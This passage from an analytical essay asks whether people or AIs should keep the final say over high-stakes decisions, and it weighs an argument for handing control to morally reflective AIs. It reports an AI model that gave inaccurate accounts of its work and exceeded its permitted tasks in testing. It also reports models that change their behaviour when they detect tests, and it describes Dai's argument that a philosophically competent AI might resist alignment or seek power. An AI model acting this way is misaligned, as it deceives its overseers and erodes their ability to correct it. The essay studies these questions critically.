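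Real people can go back and reconsider the arguments they heard early on, which should weaken the effect of the order in which they heard them. An AI could also simulate the reflection with the arguments in thousands of different orders and act only where nearly all the simulations agree. This is an advantage over a single debate among living people, who can't forget what they heard first. But the simulations could still share a mistake, and someone would have to choose which arguments to include.

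### Would people converge?

If nearly everyone reached the same conclusions after good reflection, the choice of procedure would matter much less. In 2025 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that we shouldn't expect such agreement. The hopeful case requires most people, or those with most of the power, to discover the correct moral view and be motivated to follow it. If there is no moral truth independent of people's attitudes, there is less reason to expect people who start with different views to converge. Even if there is one, people might recognise it and still pursue something else.

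They also warn against reading too much into present agreement. People with very different aims all want health, peace and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Once technology provides these in abundance, people's remaining differences may matter more. One person might want to fill the galaxy with blissful minds, while another might want to leave it untouched.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in compromise. If one group cares mainly about life on Earth and another about distant galaxies, each could get nearly everything it wants. Threats could spoil such bargains, since a group might gain by threatening to create what others hate. Some disputes also leave little to trade. Someone who thinks destructive scanning is murder won't be satisfied by a promise to scan only volunteers.

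Armstrong gives a reason to distrust convergence even if it happens. If people with very different values all end up with the same simple view, the procedure may have thrown away most of what they cared about. Consistency doesn't show that their values were preserved, since a completely indifferent person is also perfectly consistent. Convergence would be better evidence if people who started far apart agreed while keeping their other values.

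### Checking the AI's answer

Suppose an AI reports that everyone's improved self would approve of the emulation programme. Nobody can ask those improved selves whether the prediction is correct. We can test a program that learns Go by whether it wins, but Armstrong notes that there is no ideal set of values to compare with an AI's result. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted approval will also favour overrated plans, as choosing by real ratings does.

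People could inspect the result themselves. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and decide whether the AI could proceed. But he expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so the judge might reject real progress. Armstrong similarly expects people to reject any machine-generated account of their values, however accurate it is. A judge who might approve a bad future or reject a good one is still useful protection against an obvious disaster.

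Armstrong also argues that a rough approximation should avoid terrible outcomes. If it is clear to us that people wouldn't want an AI to end all human contact to prevent the pain it sometimes causes, it should be clear to a very intelligent AI too. This is reassuring about mistakes that people can recognise, but it helps little with the question of whether an imperfect copy is the same person, because people can't tell which answer is the mistake.

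Developers could at least test small improvements in judgement. They could ask an AI to predict what people will think about emulation after a month of study, keep the predictions secret, and compare them with what those people say when the month ends. If the AI failed, developers would have no reason to trust its predictions of what the same people would think after a thousand years. If it passed, it could show people the objections it expects them to accept later so that they could consider them now, although the AI would be choosing what they read.

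## Should people keep the final say?

Even if an AI accurately predicts what people would conclude after long reflection, somebody has to decide whether to act on the prediction. People currently make that decision, but some writers want a hand-off, a deliberate transfer of the final say over important decisions from people to AI systems.

### The case for hand-off

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that the best future is one in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation.) The proposal isn't meant for today's AIs. Before a hand-off, AIs should meet six conditions:

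- People have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, either from consistently good behaviour when they could misbehave or from methods that reveal their motives.
- They are good at philosophy, want to find moral truths, and sometimes hold moral views that nobody else holds.
- They remain willing to change their values and don't try to make their present ones permanent.
- Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons.
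- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more intelligent than people before they receive most of them.
- They have done well in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have advised people on bigger decisions.

Advanced AIs could make better decisions than people, partly because developers can build them with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped human character without any such aims. A superintelligent AI could also solve problems that people can't, and respond in time to threats that develop faster than anyone can think.

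Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to revise their values through moral argument because present values probably contain serious mistakes. Past societies tortured prisoners and oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid grave moral error. People might later neglect the suffering of digital minds, for example, much as they now barely consider the suffering of wild animals.

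A mistake in population ethics could be just as serious. On critical-level theories, an extra happy life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. If total welfare is highest in a world with huge numbers of barely happy lives, that world might be worse than nothing on a critical-level theory, and the best world on that theory might have only about 1 per cent as much total welfare.

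Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. If people stay in charge, he expects that nobody will guide the world by moral views, and he guesses that the result would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, human rule then leads to a world worth at most 1. If handing control to an AI would lead either to the best world or to one worth nothing, it would be worth trying with a success chance of just over 1 per cent. But if failure would be as bad as success would be good, the chance of success would have to be above 50.5 per cent. The guesses therefore can't justify a hand-off without an estimate of how bad failure would be.

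### Objections to a human veto

One compromise is to let AIs advise and people decide. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. A person who must approve every step may also be too slow.

People may also ignore good moral advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and people might likewise ignore an AI's advice about wild animals or digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog expects the worst remaining errors to be the hardest to correct, because people will already have corrected the ones they didn't mind giving up.

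The chess comparison works only if Carlsen wants to win. If he might have taken a bribe to lose, an amateur who could block obvious blunders would be useful. Chess results also show who plays better, but no result can show that an AI was right to fill a galaxy with digital minds. The point about unwelcome advice is stronger, but people would resist monstrous recommendations as well as enlightened ones, and a veto is meant to let them block the monstrous ones.

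A veto may also mean little if the person can't understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one story, humans may study the world freely but may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts the question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants.

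If AI becomes as far superior to people as people are to ants, people with a veto will either block enormous benefits or approve things they don't understand. Conitzer accepts that future AI may not be that far ahead. For example, it could be much faster than people but still produce plans that people can follow with effort and help. Letting people keep the final say is easier to defend in that case.

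### Reasons for people to keep it

The main reason for people to keep the final say is that nobody can yet verify an AI's values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks current models to prioritize not undermining human oversight over their broader ethical principles. Anthropic doesn't think oversight is more important than being good, but imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

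Anthropic's models don't have to obey every order, even one from Anthropic. But when people with proper authority act as a check on a model, for instance by telling it to stop, the model must not undermine them. Anthropic wants this to hold even when the model is confident that its reasoning is right. A model with faulty values could be just as confident, so confidence can't show that it is safe to let a model act alone.

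Anthropic limits this priority to the present period of AI development. Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes a passage expressing the hope that Claude will follow the true ethics, if there is one. Anthropic and Bentham's Bulldog disagree less than it first appears, since both want AIs with good values of their own and neither wants to give unverified AIs control.

Another reason for people to keep the final say is to preserve the ability to correct errors. Human errors are familiar, and courts, elections and rival institutions exist partly to catch them. Copies of one AI may all make the same error at once. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people have also kept harmful institutions for very long periods, and that leaving power with people is also risky. This is true, but keeping power is easier to reverse, because people can hand it over later but would depend on the AI to return it. Bentham's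 Bulldog accepts that an early hand-off should be reversible, perhaps through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Such a process would work only if the AI obeyed a decision it might consider a serious mistake.

Legitimacy matters as well as competence. People may have a right to a say in decisions that govern their lives, even if someone else would decide better. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a vote may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, and compares handing decisions to an AI with electing representatives. But voters can remove their representatives, and they might not be able to take decisions back from an AI.

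The essay also argues that human rule would exclude most of those affected, because digital minds could vastly outnumber people. If those minds are conscious, this is a serious objection to giving people all the power. But if digital minds could vote, a company could win elections by running a billion copies of an AI that shares its views. Someone would have to decide which digital minds to create before the vote, and that decision would largely determine the result.

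### Do current AIs meet the conditions?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own testing. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back.

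Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. A model must work past some obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may treat a missing permission as just another obstacle. This model became more capable and less trustworthy at the same time, so the conditions for hand-off may not improve together.

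Astra's failure doesn't refute the case for hand-off, because a model like this plainly fails the essay's first condition. The tests also revealed the problem before release, which let people use their final say well. A model that behaved well only during tests would be harder to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This training could fix the fault, but it could also teach a model what testers look for.

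After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government safety institutes, reported that some leading models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found so many signs of this in a Claude 4.6 model that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The contributors also warned that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight. They made it a priority to find ways of verifying the AI overseers.

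There is much less evidence that AIs have better moral judgement than people. Bentham's Bulldog would probably prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job, and says that AIs are already nicer and more reflective. The essay offers this as an impression, without data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite more direct comparisons, which found that sycophantic models took the user's side more often than human judges did in the same situations, and that users trusted these models more than less flattering ones. If people were asked which adviser seems wiser, their answers would therefore partly reflect how much each adviser flattered them.

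It would also be hard to test an AI's ability in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better than the best humans, or designing a benchmark. A benchmark needs agreed answers, and philosophers agree least on the questions where a hand-off would matter most. Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs to hold some moral views that nobody else holds. An expert would have to decide whether such a view is a discovery or a mistake, and even professional philosophers' verdicts can change with the order in which they consider cases.

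An AI's success in running a company would be useful evidence of its competence and honesty. But a company's owners can see the results of its decisions within a few years, so they can dismiss a bad manager. The AI's success there would be little evidence of how it would decide whether to start the brain-emulation programme.

### Safety before morality

Even an AI that follows moral principles may be dangerous. For example, an AI that pursued only the greatest total benefit might sacrifice many people in medical experiments. An AI can also be safe without being good. An abusive chatbot is safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore it.

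To trust an AI's morality, people would have to be confident that they chose the right principles, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it finds good approximations when it can't work out exact answers. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 66 per cent. That isn't enough for an AI with the power to end humanity, since people can usually relax a safety measure later but can't undo extinction.

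It may also be reasonable to resist an AI whose morality is correct. In an essay published in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans. He thought people would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to their own kind. Conitzer asks about a similar case in which the right outcome is for humanity to die out gradually and for a particular kind of lizard to fill the universe. Many people who believe in moral truth would probably still refuse. If there are no moral truths, people have even less reason to put the AI's principles above their own wish to survive.

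These arguments support giving people the power to prevent catastrophe, but not control over everything. Safety rules are also hard to write. Nearly every action has some tiny chance of causing a disaster, so a ban on all such actions would stop the AI from doing almost anything. A rule that bans only actions above a certain level of risk needs a further principle for cases where every option exceeds that level. Otherwise, the AI would treat a thousand deaths and human extinction as equally forbidden.

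### Alignment against philosophical competence

A hand-off needs AIs that are both aligned with people and good at philosophy. In December 2025 Dai argued that these requirements may conflict. Nobody has settled what values are or whether moral truths exist, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about both. On some plausible views, an AI should follow moral truth rather than human wishes where the two differ, or follow what its own values would become after reflection. An AI that took these views seriously could not be certain that it should stay aligned with people.

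Dai thinks a wise person this uncertain would gather useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait for philosophy to make progress. A wise AI might reason that it should do the same for itself, which is close to what people fear from a power-seeking AI.

Training could hide this conflict instead of resolving it. If developers reward an AI for being sure that it should serve people, it may learn to believe there are no moral truths, because that belief fits best with the reward. It might instead express uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or learn to conceal its doubts. In each case, people could hand moral questions to an AI whose training had damaged its ability to answer them. Dai was still unsure how much weight to give the argument, which he had only recently thought of.

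One reader suggested that developers could divide the tasks among separate systems. One would do philosophy without any aims of its own, another would plan on behalf of human institutions, and simpler tools would follow instructions. This might avoid much of the conflict, but it would also keep the final say with people, who would have to decide what to do with the philosophy.

Anthropic instead argues that a good person in Claude's position would accept oversight for now, because oversight can prevent extreme and unexpected harm. An AI that doubts its own values has a good reason to agree, but that reason weakens as the AI grows more confident, which is when a hand-off would look most attractive to it. Dai makes the related point that an AI that is better at philosophy than its overseers may find it hard to justify corrigibility when it can see that their corrections are wrong.

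### Dividing authority

People and AIs could divide power between them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests people could keep full control of the solar system while AIs decide how to use more distant resources. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they might give up very little that they want. But this wouldn't help with the emulation programme, because both sides' moral concerns apply to the same people on Earth.

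Governments could also require the leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone carries it out. This would help if one company had secretly built an AI to serve the company's own interests. It would help less with mistakes the AIs share, such as a false belief common in the text they all learned from.

Power could also be split among moral theories. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are no moral truths, AIs should decide as if they were a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, the total theory gets 50 per cent of the seats, critical-level theories get 20 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent go to person-affecting views, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people.

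The outcome depends heavily on this parliament's decision rule. Suppose it votes on whether to fill distant galaxies with barely happy lives. The total theory's members vote yes and everyone else votes no, tying the vote at 50 to 50. A shift of one percentage point in the estimate of what people would believe after reflection would then determine the use of every galaxy. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to seats would make the result less sensitive to small errors in that estimate, although the critical-level members might still regard the total theory's half as a disaster.

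*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a different division, in which people limit an AI's information and how often it may act. A doctor has to decide which patients to treat. Treatment is worth 1 if it helps a patient and −1 if it harms one, and not treating a patient is worth 0. The doctor knows what share of each group would benefit but not which patients. An AI might be able to identify those patients, but it might also want to harm people. The doctor therefore sets how many patients to treat, and the AI chooses which ones.

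Suppose 40 of 100 patients would benefit. Without the AI, the best choice is to treat nobody, which is worth 0. The table shows what happens when the doctor limits the data so that it can never show that a patient's chance of benefit is outside a certain range. It assumes the data is as informative as the limits allow.

| Range of chances the data can show | Patients treated | Value if the AI is aligned | Value if it is misaligned |
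|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 40 | +40 | −40 |
| 20 to 100% | 25 | +25 | −15 |
| 0 to 80% | 50 | +30 | −50 |

With full data, the doctor should use the AI only if its chance of being aligned is above 50 per cent. If the data can't identify the patients whom treatment is almost certain to harm, a chance above 37.5 per cent is enough. Hiding which patients will almost certainly benefit raises the threshold to 62.5 per cent. Fudenberg and Liang prove a general version of this result. Where a treatment is more likely to harm than to help, the designer should never limit how clearly the data can show who will benefit, but may need to limit how clearly it can show who will be harmed. The reverse holds where the treatment usually helps.

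This lets people use an AI without verifying its values or following its reasoning. But people have to know the success rate in advance and make many similar decisions. Nobody knows the success rate of emulation programmes, and a country will decide only once whether to start one. Such limits could be more useful after that decision, when some results are known and the decisions are smaller and more frequent.

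The law can reserve certain powers for people. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret, disregard, override and reverse the systems' outputs. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a full hand-off would eventually require giving AIs control of the legal system. A country could therefore let AIs take on more and more of its work while letting only people change the law, although that power is useful only while someone can enforce it against the AIs.

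### Protecting moral inquiry

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed in 2026 that an AI should protect the conditions in which moral inquiry can continue, without aiming at any final morality. The AI would preserve people, their institutions and their freedom to think, and guarantee a minimum level of welfare for every existing being that matters morally. Within those limits, different values could flourish.

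Millidge rejects an AI that simply obeys someone. Even the worst dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, which put some limit on how badly they could rule. A ruler with perfectly obedient AIs would not need these people, so that limit would disappear. Millidge also distrusts plans to have AIs solve ethics and then act on the answer, because they usually include no way to detect and correct an AI that drifts off course. His process would have no planned end, unlike the long reflection.

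The AI would assign probabilities to many moral theories and change them no more than new arguments or experiences require. In mathematical terms, it would choose the new probabilities q that satisfy whatever has been learned and make

Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

as small as possible, where p stands for the old probabilities. Suppose the AI begins with the parliament's shares, 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and then finds good reason to lower the total theory to 40. The other two rise to 36 and 24 per cent, which keeps their ratio at three to two, because nothing the AI has learned favours either over the other.

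The mathematics doesn't determine which experiences or arguments should count as moral evidence, and Millidge leaves that question open. He also accepts that the protected limits contain moral judgements of their own. The AI would enforce these limits against everyone, including people who wanted to change them, so people would give up the final say over them. This could matter a great deal for the emulation programme. An AI that must preserve existing people has to forbid destructive scanning if a copy is a different person, but might permit it if the copy is the same person. To apply the limit, the AI would have to decide whether a copy is the same person, which the proposal was meant to leave open.

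### Is the final say real?

Human control can also disappear while the rules still require a person's approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent may produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to what she is approving. Someone who rarely does the work herself also loses the skill to tell when it has gone wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because people get less practice as machines improve, yet still have to take over in the hardest cases.

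Giving people the final say can make AI harder to oversee when developers train on their approvals. If a tired reviewer approves any fluent plan and developers count her approvals as successes, the next AI learns to write fluent plans that discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, not an experiment of their own. Some of the evidence is preliminary, including a finding that people who write essays with AI show weaker connections between brain areas. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also expect AI abilities to grow faster than people can adapt. Experience with routine agents may not apply to a single famous decision, which a government would study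 closely. But ministers would probably rely on officials who use AI every day, and those officials may have lost the skills to find a flaw in its advice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer record her own view before she sees the AI's, practise the work without AI, take enforced breaks, and have nothing to gain from approval. An employer can also plant errors to see whether she notices them. If she catches 12 out of 20, she probably misses a large share of similar errors in real work, although with so few trials her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Planted errors can test whether she checks a plan's arithmetic or its sources, but not whether she would notice a mistake about the value of an unprecedented life, because nobody knows which answer to plant as the mistake.

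A real final say also requires that people be able to say no without causing a disaster. If AIs ran the hospitals, power stations and food supply, a government might keep the legal right to switch them off but never dare to use it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks competition will eventually push people out of most important decisions, so what matters is which AIs take over. That prospect is a reason to build AIs with good values even while people are in charge, but not a good reason to hurry a hand-off, since people can still slow or prevent their own loss of control by keeping essential services able to run without AI.

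### Where the sides really differ

Both sides agree that people shouldn't give power to misaligned AIs, but they disagree about how soon anyone will be able to identify such AIs. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, partly because a misaligned superintelligence might have killed everyone by then. That evidence would come too late to help people decide whether to trust an AI. A better test would be for researchers to train hidden aims into some models and ask independent teams to find them, using methods that work even if a model can detect that it is being tested. Defenders of human control should be more willing to hand over limited powers if the teams regularly succeed, while regular failure should persuade supporters of hand-off to wait.

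People who care mainly about the far future should expect to lose little by delaying a hand-off to AI. Ord estimates that a century's delay would put about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If better testing during that century raised the chance of a good hand-off from 60 to 61 per cent, the gain would be hundreds of thousands of times larger than the loss. Bentham's Bulldog mostly leaves the timing open, but worries that attempts to prevent a hand-off in the short term could prevent it permanently. There would be a strong reason to make the hand-off sooner if evidence showed that people were about to make bad values or institutions permanent, or that many digital minds were already suffering under human control.

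The sides also disagree about whether AIs would discover anything when they reflect on ethics. Conitzer thinks people who believe in moral truth may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, because there would be a truth for it to find. Defenders of human control should take the possibility of moral discovery more seriously if AIs with very different training kept reaching the same surprising moral conclusions, by arguments that people could follow and couldn't refute. If the conclusions instead depended on each developer's training choices, supporters of handing decisions to AIs would have to accept that doing so gives power to the developers' values.

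Bentham's Bulldog predicts that people will ignore moral advice. Researchers could test this much sooner by giving citizens' assemblies the best arguments from several AIs for changing how people treat animals, then seeing whether the members change their votes and whether governments change their policies. If people often accept unwelcome conclusions, there is less to gain by taking the decision away from them. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because only someone who already thought the advice was right would count it as a failure.

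No experiment can show whether people have a right to govern themselves even when an AI would govern better. Someone who believes in that right can still let an AI make many decisions, as long as people can take the power back. Governments could test whether they can by giving an AI control of something limited, such as a city's transport budget, and withdrawing it without warning while the AI rates its plan as successful. If the AI resisted, that would be reason enough not to hand over power, but if it always complied, people could trust it somewhat more with decisions they can reverse.
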